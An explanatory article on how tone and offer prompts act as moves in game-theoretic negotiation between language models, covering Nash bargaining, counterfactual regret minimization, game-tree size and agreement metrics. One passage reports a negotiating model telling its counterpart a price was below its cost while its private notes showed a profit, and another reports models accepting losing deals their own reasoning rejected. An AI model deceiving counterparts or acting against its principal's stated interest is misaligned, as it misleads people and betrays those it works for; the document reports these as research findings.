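# How tone prompts and offer prompts steer language models in text negotiation

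## Bargaining between language models: the background

Tone prompts and offer prompts are short instructions that steer a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a prompt) while it negotiates. A tone prompt, such as "be assertive", sets the manner of the next message and leaves the terms to the model. An offer prompt, such as "propose Thursday", sets the terms and leaves the wording to the model. Researchers insert one of these instructions at a turn of the negotiation and treat it as the agent's move in a game. The instruction is called an action prompt, and the finite list an agent can choose from is its action space. This list lets an algorithm search for good moves and lets an experimenter check how often agents agree and who gains.

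Language models already bargain over real goods. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes Project Deal, in which about seventy people at the AI company Anthropic let agents built on its model Claude buy and sell for them for a week in December 2025. The agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000 in total.

Most research uses simulations instead, because the experimenter then knows what everything is worth to each side. In one of the games that Erdogan and colleagues ran, two copies of a model each hold a stock of goods. Each copy has private values, meaning that its prompt states what a unit of each good is worth to it, while the other copy's prompt may not. They take turns writing messages, up to eight in total, and on each turn a copy can propose a trade, counter, accept or just talk. If one accepts, the trade goes through. If the messages run out first,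 both keep what they had.

### One banana for some kiwis

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) had models trade fruit in this way in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*. In their sample prompt, a player called Bob has two bananas, values a banana at 5 and a kiwi at 3, and is about to write to Suzy. If Suzy has plenty of kiwis and values a banana at 6 and a kiwi at 1, then when Bob trades her one banana for k kiwis, he gains 3k − 5 and she gains 6 − k.

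| Kiwis for one banana (k) | Bob's gain | Suzy's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 5 | −10 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 13 | 0 | 0 |

Each gain in the table is that player's surplus, which is how much more a deal is worth to a party than no deal. Without a deal, both players keep their fruit, so each has a payoff of 0. Bob loses at one kiwi and Suzy breaks even at six, so the range of possible agreement, the set of deals from which both gain, runs from two kiwis to five.

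Every deal in that range is a Pareto improvement on no deal, meaning it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. No deal in the range is a Pareto improvement on another, because each further kiwi helps Bob and leaves Suzy worse off. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) made the same distinction between the "efficiency" side of bargaining, the search for changes that profit both, and the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other. Getting from no deal to three kiwis is a matter of efficiency, while getting from three to four is a matter of distribution. Schelling argued that in distribution, each party is guided mainly by what it expects the other to accept.

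Sales for money have the same structure with simpler arithmetic. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which an object costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. Both gain at any price in between, and the total surplus is always 20. OpenAI's GPT-4, playing the buyer, paid 41 on average and so took nearly all of the surplus.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses a few assumptions to identify the reasonable deal in the range. The parties do not settle on a deal if another would give both of them more. If their positions are symmetric, they gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen does not change their choice. Since each person's scale of value is arbitrary, the only rule that fits is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains, called the Nash bargaining solution. For Bob and Suzy, it is four kiwis, with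 gains of 7 and 2.

Maximizing the product of the gains gives the same deal whatever units each side's values are in. Maximizing the sum does not, though it may seem more natural. With the values as given, the sum is largest at five kiwis, the top of the range. Multiplying all of Suzy's values by ten leaves her preferences unchanged but moves the largest sum to two kiwis. The product is largest at four kiwis in both cases.

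Nash's result assumes that each party fully knows the other's tastes, which is not the case when values are private, and that the parties can agree on a lottery between deals. With lotteries allowed, Bob and Suzy's exact solution would be four kiwis with probability 5/6 and three with probability 1/6. Because the agents trade whole kiwis and don't know each other's values, the Nash solution is useful for judging a deal but is a poor prediction of what they will do.

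Erdogan and colleagues measure deals against it. In their price bargaining, a sale at price p between a seller with cost c and a buyer with value v scores 4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)². An even split scores 1 and no deal scores 0. With a cost of 40 and a value of 60, a price of 41 would score 0.19. Unlike a count of deals, the score reflects how evenly each deal divides the gain. When copies of GPT-5.1 could exchange four messages and knew only that some profitable price existed, they agreed in 70% of games, and their agreements scored 0.84 on average. When both sides saw the exact cost and value, they agreed in 93.3% of games, but the agreements were much more lopsided, scoring 0.24 on average.

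### Strategy, best response and equilibrium

A strategy gives a move for every situation in which a player might have to choose. "Ask for four kiwis" is a single move, while "Ask for four, and come down to three if she refuses" is closer to a strategy. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most, given the other player's strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy.

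In the shortest version of the fruit trade, Bob asks for a number of kiwis, Suzy accepts or refuses, and the game ends. The usual advice for games played in turns, which the economics site Econlib also gives, is to look ahead and reason back. Suzy does better by accepting any request up to five kiwis, because she earns nothing if she refuses. If Bob knows her values, he can foresee this, so his best response is to ask for five. These two strategies form an equilibrium in which Bob gets 10 of the 11 points of surplus.

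This is not the only equilibrium. If Suzy's strategy is to refuse anything above two kiwis, Bob's best response is to ask for two, and Suzy then has nothing to gain by changing her strategy. That is also an equilibrium, although it depends on a threat that Suzy would regret carrying out if Bob asked for four. Even failing to reach a deal can be an equilibrium. If Bob demands seven kiwis and Suzy refuses everything, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. An equilibrium is therefore stable against one-sided changes, but the deal may be unfair, or there may be no deal at all.

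Models sometimes behave as the look-ahead argument predicts. Erdogan and colleagues ran price bargaining with only two messages, one offer and one reply, and full knowledge on both sides. In the deals that closed, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when they replied. Longer talks weakened this advantage for several models. As talks lengthened from two messages to six, the average score among agreements rose from 0.06 to 0.83 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and from 0.24 to 0.92 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

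When values are private, Bob has to guess what the fruit is worth to Suzy. Say he knows that a kiwi is worth 1 to her, but a banana might be worth 6 or 4. If he asks for three kiwis for a banana, she accepts in either case and he gains 4. If he asks for five, he gains 10 when the banana is worth 6 to her and nothing otherwise. Asking for five therefore has the higher expected gain if he thinks the chance of the banana being worth 6 is above 40%. If the two values are equally likely, he should ask for five, even though half the time Suzy will refuse and they will miss a trade for three kiwis that would have suited both. So a negotiation can fail without either side having made a mistake.

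Strategic behaviour, in this setting, means choosing moves for their effect on the other side's choices and on one's own payoff. Using the term requires no claim about what a model intends. In one transcript from Erdogan and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. In its unshared notes, the seller wrote that 25 would bring a profit of 2.6 and that it should push for more. The buyer then wrote in its notes that the seller's cost was "somewhat above 25", and raised its offer to 26. The seller's false statement was strategic because it was aimed at the buyer's next offer. It was also a poor move, or at least the seller followed it badly, because the seller refused 26 as well and both sides ended with nothing.

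### The same prompt with a tone and with an offer

Here is Bob's prompt, condensed from the one that Gemp and colleagues print, with a tone prompt in the third line:

```
Your fruit: 1 apple, 2 bananas
Worth to you: apple 10, banana 5, blueberry 1, kiwi 3
Instruction: Use a calm tone.
Write Bob's next message to Suzy.
```

And here it is with an offer prompt in the same place:

```
Your fruit: 1 apple, 2 bananas
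Worth to you: apple 10, banana 5, blueberry 1, kiwi 3
Instruction: Propose one banana for four kiwis.
Write Bob's next message to Suzy.
```

The two prompts differ in only one line. The first gives the model a tone, and the model must decide which fruit to ask for and how much. With the second, the model already has the terms and decides whether to be warm, curt or apologetic about them. The second prompt is an adaptation, since Gemp and colleagues gave the model only tones in the fruit game. They used offers in a different game, where two players schedule a meeting and each move is a day of the week to propose. For comparison, they kept an uninformative option, "any", which fills the same line without steering the model.

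A tone prompt leaves the terms of the offer open. In one game, a model told to be assertive asked for four kiwis in return for one banana, which happens to be the Nash solution for Bob and Suzy. A model told to be submissive signed its letter "Your humble servant" but made a demanding request, asking for three apples in return for one banana.

Other designs separate the offer from the message. In the price negotiations of *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a move consists of a decision (offer, accept or reject), a price, and a message in ordinary language. An offer prompt acts on the price and a tone prompt on the message. Tone prompts may therefore have little effect, because the message may not matter much once the price has its own field. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, tested this by removing the messages and leaving only the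 numerical offers. Averaged across all models, the buyers' share of the surplus changed little, although it rose for some models and fell for others. In the fruit game, the offer exists only inside the text, so a change of tone could affect the deal more.

### Why researchers constrain the model

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why simply telling a model to negotiate well falls short. First, general-purpose models accept deals at a loss and fail to walk away when no profitable deal exists. The researchers attribute these mistakes to training that rewards fluent and agreeable text. Second, results are hard to measure in free conversation, where a price might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. An experimenter who cannot tell which it is cannot compute anyone's payoff.

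The first reason partly holds up with better models. Bergemann and colleagues ran 15,000 negotiations between five models, now a generation or more old, which made their offers through a separate command. When a profitable price existed, each model accepted a losing deal less than 1% of the time, but when none existed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its games against a hard-bargaining buyer, OpenAI's o3.

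Newer models still sometimes try to accept losing prices. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 13 of 180 price negotiations in which Erdogan and colleagues hid the other side's exact value. In 11 of the 13, it had recommended refusal in its written explanation. One buyer that valued the item at 41.4 agreed to pay 55, even though it had calculated in its notes that this was a loss.

Failure to close deals is a weaker argument for constraining models than it used to be. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models and found that the leading ones close nearly every deal that can profit both sides, but differ in how much of the surplus they win. Detailed advice also helps a strong model considerably. The trading prompt of Erdogan and colleagues is about as thorough a version of "negotiate well" as one could write. It explains how to calculate one's own gain and warns against stopping at the first offer that helps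 both sides. When each side also knew which good the other preferred, GPT-6 Sol reached 97.7% of the largest possible total gain with this prompt, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna reached 68.9%. The case for constraining the best current models therefore seems to rest more on measurement and control than on incompetence.

A finite list of instructions lets an experimenter control how a language model negotiates. If the only instruction is "Negotiate well", the experimenter has nothing to vary and can't test whether another move would have earned more. Algorithms that compute equilibria also need moves they can enumerate, and there are far too many possible messages from Bob to Suzy. Treating the instructions as the moves makes enumeration possible. If Bob and Suzy write two messages each and choose one of four tones every time, there are 4⁴ = 256 sequences of instructions, which a computer can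 go through one by one. Gemp and colleagues require only that the list be finite. It could even include a choice of which language model writes the next message.

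## An instruction as a move in a game

An algorithm needs more than a list of instructions to search for an equilibrium. The game must also specify whose turn it is, what that player knows, when the talk ends and what each ending is worth. Gemp and colleagues specify these by treating a dialogue as an extensive-form game, game theory's standard way of representing players who move in turn.

An extensive-form game is a tree. Play starts at the root, every branch is a move, and every leaf is an ending with a payoff for each player. The tree also has information sets, which group the points that a player cannot tell apart, as Deng, Wang and Savani explain in *From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (2025). Their software uses language models to turn a game's written rules into such a tree. Gemp and colleagues first had to decide what counts as a move in a conversation,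 which has no list of moves like the one written rules usually provide.

### The parts of the game

Their definition has eight parts. The right-hand column applies each one to the fruit trade between Bob and Suzy.

| Symbol | Part | In the fruit trade |
|---|---|---|
| N | The players | Bob and Suzy |
| c | Chance, an extra player that makes the random moves | The randomness in how the model words a message |
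| A | The finite set of actions | Calm, assertive, submissive, any |
| H | The histories, meaning all possible sequences of moves from the start | "Bob assertive, wording 2, Suzy calm, wording 1" is one |
| τ | A rule giving whose turn it is after each history | Bob, chance, Suzy, chance, and so on |
| S | The information states | What Bob or Suzy knows when choosing a tone |
| Z | The terminal histories, where the game is over | A deal, or no messages left |
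| u | The payoffs at each terminal history | The change in value of each player's basket |

A history records every move, including moves that one of the players cannot see. An information state contains only what the player to move knows. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, a player holding the Queen does not know whether the other player holds the Jack or the King. The two possibilities are different histories but the same information state, so the player must use the same strategy in both.

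In the fruit trade, every message goes into a public thread, so Bob and Suzy both know all the text. Suzy does not know Bob's values or which tone instruction was in his prompt, although she may guess the tone from his letter. If "calm" and "submissive" produced the same letter, she would be in the same information state after either. Each player remembers its own past instructions, which game theorists call perfect recall. Games without it can take much more computation to solve.

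Each action in the game is an instruction to the model. In an earlier version of the work, *States as Strings as Strategies* (2024), Gemp, Bachrach and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is to treat each possible message as an action, but the solver would then have to find the best wording itself, which wastes the model's ability to write. The other is to treat the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, as the player's choice. But an equilibrium may not exist when players choose from a continuous range of weights, and a person cannot tell from the weights what the strategy is. A list of instructions is finite and easy to read, and it leaves the writing to the model. The paper cites a precedent from the board game Diplomacy, where an agent built by Meta's AI lab FAIR wrote its messages to fit a chosen "intent".

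### One turn, step by step

Suppose that it is Bob's turn and that the solver has already worked out a strategy for him.

1. The program collects Bob's information state: the thread so far, his fruit, his values and the tones he has used.
2. The strategy gives a probability for each tone at this state, perhaps 75% for calm and 25% for assertive. The program draws one of them, say assertive.
3. The program puts the instruction to use an assertive tone into Bob's prompt.
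4. Chance moves. The program picks one of a few random seeds, each with the same probability. A seed is a number that settles the model's random choices, so the same prompt and seed always produce the same message.
5. The model writes the message, and the program adds it to the thread.
6. The program checks whether the game is over, either because the players have used up their messages or because a language model judges that the conversation has ended. If it is not over, Suzy moves.
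7. At the end, a second language model reads the thread and both players' private information, and calculates the payoffs.

The fourth step lets the tree represent a language model. Bob controls the instruction but not the exact words that follow from it, so the solver must average over several possible letters. Gemp and colleagues' sample configuration has only two seeds. With two letters for each tone, the solver may favour a tone because one letter happened to be persuasive.

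The model that scores the ending first works out who gives what to whom. In one example, Alina receives a banana, worth 5 to her, and gives up two kiwis, worth 1 each, so her payoff is 3. Elroy values the fruit the same way and has a payoff of −3. It would be hard to write code that extracts such a deal from a letter, but the model also makes mistakes, such as counting a counteroffer as a deal.

### Three lists of actions, and "any"

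Gemp and colleagues apply the method to three games, using Google's PaLM 2 models from 2023.

| Game | What each player knows privately | Action prompts | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading fruit | Its own fruit and values | Tones: calm, assertive, submissive | Change in the value of its basket |
| Scheduling a meeting | The days it is free and how much it values each day | Days of the week | Its value for the agreed day, or 0 without agreement |
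| Public debate | Nothing listed; one side argues for a statement and the other against | Logos, ethos, pathos | A score from a language model that judges the arguments |

Of Aristotle's three modes of persuasion, logos appeals to reason, ethos to the speaker's standing and pathos to emotion. The debates are about everyday matters, such as whether dogs make better companions than cats.

The same negotiation can use different lists of instructions. In another experiment, the researchers kept the scheduling negotiation but replaced the days on the list with tones, leaving the model to decide which day to propose. The players, values and payoffs stayed the same, but the game was different because the players had different moves.

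The action "any" means no guidance. The baseline player chooses "any" at every turn, while the steered player follows the solver. Both play in the same game tree, so the researchers can compare them without building a second game. "Any" is also one of the four tones the solver can choose, so it can leave a message unsteered when no other tone does better.

Gemp and colleagues describe "any" as a workaround their code required. They intended a model given this instruction to perform much like a model given none, but that is an assumption, because telling a model to use any tone still draws attention to tone. A gain over "any" may therefore differ a little from a gain over a model with no tone instruction.

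### Counterfactual regret minimization

Gemp and colleagues then solve the tree by counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (2007) and tested on poker. A player's regret for an action is how much more it would have earned by taking that action than by following its current strategy. CFR calculates regrets separately at each information state and shifts probability towards the actions with the most regret.

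The algorithm plays the game against itself many times:

1. At every information state, give each action the same probability.
2. For each action a, calculate v(a), the player's expected payoff if it chooses a at this state and both players otherwise follow their current strategies. Calculate v, the expected payoff of the current mix of actions.
3. Calculate the regret r(a) = w × (v(a) − v). The weight w is the probability that the other player and chance make the moves that lead to this state. It leaves out the player's own moves, as if the player had tried to get there, which is why the regret is "counterfactual".
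4. Add r(a) to a running total, R(a).
5. Set the new probability of each action to p(a) = R⁺(a) / ΣR⁺, where R⁺ is the running total if it is positive and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all actions at that state. If no total is positive, return to equal probabilities.
6. Repeat from step 2. At the end, return the average of all the strategies used along the way.

The fifth step is regret matching. Neller and Lanctot (2013), in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, trace it to work that Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. The rule works for any short list of moves. *TRACER* (2026), for example, applies it to a cooperative reasoning task, where the choice at each turn is whether to call a language-model agent.

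Here are two iterations for Bob's first message, with invented payoffs. No earlier move leads to this message, so w is 1.

| | Calm | Assertive | Submissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, iteration 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Expected payoff v(a) | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Regret (v = 3) | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| Probability, iteration 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Expected payoff v(a) | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret (v = 2) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
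| Total regret | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Probability, iteration 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

In the first iteration, the three tones earn 3 on average. Calm earns 1 more than that and assertive 2 more, so assertive gets twice the probability of calm. Suzy also adapts, and by the second iteration she has started to refuse assertive letters. Calm now has the largest total regret and gets most of the probability. Submissive did better than average in the second iteration, but its total regret is still negative, so its probability stays at 0.

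The strategy can change a lot from one iteration to the next. Here, the probability of choosing assertive falls from 2/3 to 1/4. The average strategy changes less, and after the first two iterations it is 1/3 calm, 1/2 assertive and 1/6 submissive.

### What the solution guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, CFR comes with a strong guarantee. Zinkevich and colleagues show that if both players' average regret is below some small number ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy alone. They also show how fast regret must fall. After T iterations, a player's average regret is at most

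Δ × I × √A / √T

where Δ is the range of its payoffs, I is the number of its information states and A is the largest number of actions at any of them. Running the algorithm four times as long halves this limit.

Bargaining is not zero-sum, because a good trade leaves both players better off than no trade. Regret still falls in such games, but Gemp and colleagues note that play converges only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of joint play in which neither player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy while the other kept to the pattern.

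A scheduling example shows why that is weaker. Suppose Bob and Suzy simultaneously name a day and meet only if the days match. Monday is worth 6 to Bob and 4 to Suzy, and Thursday is worth 4 to Bob and 6 to Suzy. If a coin flip sends both to Monday or both to Thursday, each earns 5 on average. If Bob committed to Monday before the flip while Suzy still followed the coin, he would earn only 3 on average, because she would be there half the time. Neither can gain by committing to a day in advance, so following the coin is a coarse correlated equilibrium.

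On average, each player names Monday half the time and Thursday half the time. If they choose independently at these rates, they match only half the time and earn an average of 2.5 each. Bob could raise his average to 3 by always naming Monday. The two average strategies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although the joint pattern they came from was stable in the weaker sense.

The limit on regret also guarantees little for short runs. To produce training data for a learned policy, Gemp and colleagues ran ten iterations of CFR on each game. With four actions, the limit after ten iterations is 0.63 of the payoff range for each information state. For a player with two information states, the limit is 1.26 times the range, which is more than the player could possibly lose. CFR often does far better than its limit, but showing that play in these games is stable requires measuring how much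 players could still gain by deviating.

### The size of the tree

A four-message trade has 256 possible sequences of instructions, but chance also affects which message the model writes for each instruction. If the model can write two different messages for each instruction, every turn has 4 × 2 = 8 branches, and the tree has 8⁴ = 4,096 leaves. The program has to generate 8 possible first messages, 64 second, 512 third and 4,096 fourth, or 4,680 in total, and then score all 4,096 endings.

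| Instructions | Letters per instruction | Messages in the talk | Leaves | Messages to generate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tones | 2 | 4 | 4,096 | 4,680 |
| 7 days | 2 | 4 | 38,416 | 41,370 |
| 4 tones | 10 | 4 | 2,560,000 | 2,625,640 |
| 28 pairs of tone and day | 2 | 4 | 9,834,496 | 10,013,304 |
| 4 tones | 2 | 8 | 16,777,216 | 19,173,960 |

Generating the messages one at a time, at one second each, would take 78 minutes for the first tree and 222 days for the last. Each tree covers only one trade, with one set of fruit and values. Early endings would prune some branches, and a program can generate many messages in parallel, but neither changes how quickly the numbers grow.

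Poker programs handle much larger trees. Zinkevich and colleagues solved a simplified version of Texas hold'em with about 1.65 trillion game states, using four processors that together completed about 1,700 iterations a second. They could do this because moving along a branch in poker takes almost no computation, whereas each new branch in a dialogue game requires a language model to write a message. The poker program also drew random cards in each iteration instead of going through every deal, and Gemp and colleagues expect that larger dialogue games will need similar sampling methods.

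A longer list of instructions increases the computation even if the extra instructions are useless, because the solver has to test them to rule them out. Gemp and colleagues kept their own games small. Their sample configuration allows one reply per player and counts each pairing of a recipient and a tone as an action, which makes eight actions. With two seeds, each message has 16 possible branches, so two messages give 16² = 256 leaves.

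A solved tree also covers only the dialogues in it. To extend the strategies to new games, Gemp and colleagues solved 200 generated games, converted the text of each information state into a list of 768 numbers, and trained a small neural network to predict the solver's probabilities from those numbers. In a new negotiation, the network takes the dialogue so far as input and outputs a probability for each tone, without needing a new tree.

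### Why choose again at every turn

A simpler design would have each player pick one of four tones at the start and keep it for the whole dialogue. There would then be 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of instructions to compare instead of 256, but Bob could not change his tone in response to what Suzy writes.

A persona can affect what a model does. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Game-theoretic LLM*, told Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus that it was a compassionate, friendly, helpful, pragmatic, rational or witty assistant, and its choices in simple games varied with the adjective. The "witty" assistant came closest to the game-theoretic choice, with the "rational" assistant slightly behind.

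The same researchers found that an instruction can have less effect as a negotiation gets longer. Two copies of the model talked for one to three rounds and then played the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. After talking, they mostly cooperated. The researchers then added one of six sentences to the end of the prompt for the final choice. Telling the model that it "can" choose regardless of what the other player says had little effect, but telling it that it "should" or "must" do so switched most choices to defection. This effect shrank as the number of rounds grew.

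This is one reason to reconsider the instruction at each turn, because what works after one message may not work after six. The evidence is modest, since it comes from ten runs per setting on a model that is now old. The added sentence came after the whole conversation, with no later messages following it, yet it still had less effect when the conversation was longer. Repeating the same instruction at every turn might therefore not preserve its effect.

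An instruction that changes each turn is not necessarily a move in a game. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the instruction follows a schedule. During turns 2 to 5, if there is no complete offer, the instruction is to discuss what matters to the agent. From turn 6, it is to state all the major terms. The agent has no alternative instruction at that point, so there is no regret to calculate. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), the model instead thinks of five strategies each turn and picks one. It has a choice, but the options can change every turn, so a solver has no fixed list from which to build a game tree.

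Fine-tuning, or training a model further on selected examples, changes its weights, which affects every later message until someone trains the model again or switches back to the old weights. Editing activations, the temporary numbers a model computes as it processes text, is more flexible because a researcher could make a different edit at each turn and treat a finite list of edits as an action space. But this requires access to the model's internals, while an action prompt works with any model that accepts text, and a negotiator can read the prompt.

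### Equilibria between prompts

When players choose prompts from a list, a solver can only find strategies that are stable among the prompts on that list. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, formally defines this stability for games in which both players move once, at the same time. Each player picks a prompt, and a fixed language model turns it into probabilities over actions. Two prompts form an equilibrium if neither player can raise its expected payoff by switching to another prompt on its own list.

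Zhu proves that if both lists are finite and players may choose prompts at random, at least one equilibrium exists. He also shows that against a fixed opponent, a player can never earn more with the best prompt than with the best free choice of actions, because the prompts can produce only some of the possible behaviours.

Zhu's example is rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Given a prompt to exploit the opponent's habits, the first player's model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Given a prompt to counter the last move, the second player's model plays them with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each player has one other prompt, which makes its model play all three equally often. All four pairs of prompts give an average payoff of exactly 0, although Zhu mistakenly prints small positive payoffs for two of them. His main point still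 holds. The "exploit" and "counter" prompts are an equilibrium because neither player can gain by switching prompts, but if the second player could choose its hand directly, it would always play scissors and earn 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per game.

*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (2025) works through a version with more prompts and again arrives at an equilibrium in which the players do not play all three hands equally often. The same limit applies to tones. In an equilibrium over calm, assertive, submissive and "any", Bob cannot gain by switching among those four, but he might gain from a fifth. The PSRO algorithm addresses this by adding new instructions to the list. Zhu points out that a longer list may leave a player worse off because of how the opponent responds to the new options.

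### Prompts built from parts

An action prompt can also be longer than a single line. In *Influencing LLM Multi-Agent Dialogue via Policy-Parameterized Prompts*, Bo, Hu and Liu (2026) treat the entire prompt as the action. They build it from five components: the task and persona, the dialogue so far, retrieved evidence, an optional reply template, and a set of weights. The weights range from 0 to 2 and determine how strongly the prompt stresses the persona, the dialogue and the evidence. Each weight falls into a low, middle or high band, and each band has its own instruction.

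In the adaptive version, the weights change by a fixed rule. The evidence weight starts at 1.0, in the middle band, where the prompt asks the agent to support its key claims with evidence. It drops by 0.1 each round, and by round 2 it is 0.8, in the low band, where the prompt treats evidence as optional. If the agent used no evidence in the previous round, the rule adds 0.2, which brings the weight back to the middle band. The dialogue weight rises by 0.1 each round, and by round 3 the prompt asks the agent to begin with a brief recap.

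Bo and colleagues tested the method on discussions of land use and school funding, each with three agents running on small open models for ten rounds. With the weights held constant, a light template that asked for one or two pieces of evidence raised the share of messages using evidence from 10% to 28% in the land use discussions and from 16% to 30% in the school funding discussions. They also write that a more structured template increased rebuttals, but their table shows that rebuttals fell from 28% to 22% of messages on land use and from 15% to 7% on school funding. The adaptive weights changed the overall averages little.

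This design has far more settings than a list of four tones, and a person can still read what each one does. But the agents have no payoffs, and the rule for changing the weights does not search for a best response to another agent. To use such prompts in a negotiation game, a researcher would have to add payoffs and choose a finite set of settings. Even three bands for each of three weights give 27 prompts per turn, nearly as many as the pairs of tone and day.

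## Agreement, gain and stability against a baseline

Once every ending has a payoff, an experimenter can measure whether a player benefits from choosing its instructions well. The agreement rate, the share of simulated negotiations that end in a valid deal, is the easiest outcome to count. But Bob and Suzy also care what they gain from a deal, and either may later wish they had used a different tone. An instruction can improve one of these outcomes and worsen another.

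### Agreement rate and gain

Suppose Bob can ask Suzy for two or four kiwis in return for his banana. She accepts the request for two 90% of the time and the request for four 40% of the time.

| Bob asks for | Agreement rate | Gains per deal (Bob, Suzy) | Bob's average gain | Suzy's average gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kiwis | 90% | 1, 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 kiwis | 40% | 7, 2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

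The averages count a failed negotiation as 0. When Bob asks for four kiwis instead of two, the agreement rate falls by more than half, but his average gain roughly triples, from 0.9 to 2.8. Suzy's average gain falls from 3.6 to 0.8, which lowers the total from 4.5 to 3.6. Asking for four is therefore better if the aim is to maximize Bob's own gain, but asking for two produces more deals and a larger total. Asking for two also gives a higher Nash product, which multiplies the two players' average gains (3.24 with two kiwis, 2.24 with four). Four kiwis is the Nash solution only when the deal is certain, and here the risk of refusal outweighs the better terms.

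The average gain per negotiation is the agreement rate times the average gain per deal. Zhang and colleagues report all three numbers, because agents with the same average can need opposite advice. An agent that reaches a deal in 95% of its negotiations and takes 40% of the surplus in each deal averages 38%, as does an agent that reaches a deal in 50% and takes 76%. The first should hold out for better terms, while the second should probably concede sooner.

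A high agreement rate is good only when a profitable deal exists. Zhang and colleagues also run negotiations in which the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so any price loses money for at least one of them. They count an agreement in these negotiations as an error. If an experiment mixes both kinds of negotiation and reports a single agreement rate, an agent can raise its score by accepting bad deals.

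A deal can also be worth less than its wording suggests. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries that negotiate tariffs and trade shares once a year for five years. Its program turns each signed agreement into exact terms, rejects terms that break the rules, and calculates how much the exporters can actually deliver. Each country's final score, out of 100, combines growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance and progress towards its import and export targets. The language-model agents all run on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The best of them, TACTIC, keeps a profile of each opponent and learns from the results of its earlier deals.

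| Agent | Agreement rate | Final score | Trade targets met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 15% | 38.4 | 9.2% |
| Scripted rules | 35% | 46.9 | 28.4% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 75% | 57.1 | 43.6% |
| The same, with memory of the current run | 80% | 60.2 | 54.8% |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 | 71.3% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that agreement rate is a poor proxy for value, citing a model that agreed 75% of the time but scored only 57.1. Their table supports a narrower conclusion. Agreement rate ranks all five agents in the same order as final score, but it is a poor guide to the size of the differences in score. Between the scripted agent and the step-by-step model, agreement rate rises by 40 percentage points and the score by 10.2. Between the step-by-step model and TACTIC, agreement rate rises by only 10 percentage points and the score by 11.7.

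Individual runs show why an agreement may produce little gain. In one, two countries agree on broad access for machinery, but the agreement has little effect on trade, and the unmet part of the exporter's target falls only from 24% to 21%. With narrower terms that set a specific trade share and a limited tariff cut, it falls to 10%. Sometimes the friendly language never becomes a valid term, or the terms are valid but the exporter lacks the capacity to deliver.

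In the fruit game, a simple count of agreements could also include impossible trades. In one transcript from Gemp and colleagues, a player called Elroy offers John an apple for four kiwis, although Elroy has no apples. If John accepted, the trade would still count as an agreement.

### Two senses of stability

Researchers call a result stable when it varies little from one run to the next. They also call it stable when neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. NashConv measures stability in this second sense:

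NashConv = (best_Bob − now_Bob) + (best_Suzy − now_Suzy)

Here "now" is what a player earns with its current strategy, and "best" is the most it could earn by changing that strategy while the other player keeps its own. NashConv is 0 at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

A small invented game shows how the two senses differ. Bob and Suzy each choose a tone, calm or assertive, and the model writes the letters. Each cell gives Bob's payoff, then Suzy's.

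| | Suzy calm | Suzy assertive |
|---|---|---|
| Bob calm | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bob assertive | 4, 1 | 0, 0 (no deal) |

If both players are always calm, every run ends in the same deal. But either player could earn 4 instead of 3 by switching to an assertive tone while the other stays calm, so NashConv, the sum of the two possible gains, is 2.

In another equilibrium, both players choose at random. If Suzy is calm with probability q, Bob earns 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average by being calm and 4q by being assertive. These payoffs are equal when q is 1/2, and the same calculation applies to Suzy. When both are calm half the time, neither can gain by changing, so NashConv is 0. Yet a quarter of the negotiations fail, each player earns only 2 on average, and Bob's payoff in any one run is equally likely to be 0, 1, 3 or 4.

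| Strategies | Agreement rate | Bob's average | Suzy's average | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both calm | 100% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bob assertive, Suzy calm | 100% | 4 | 1 | 0 |
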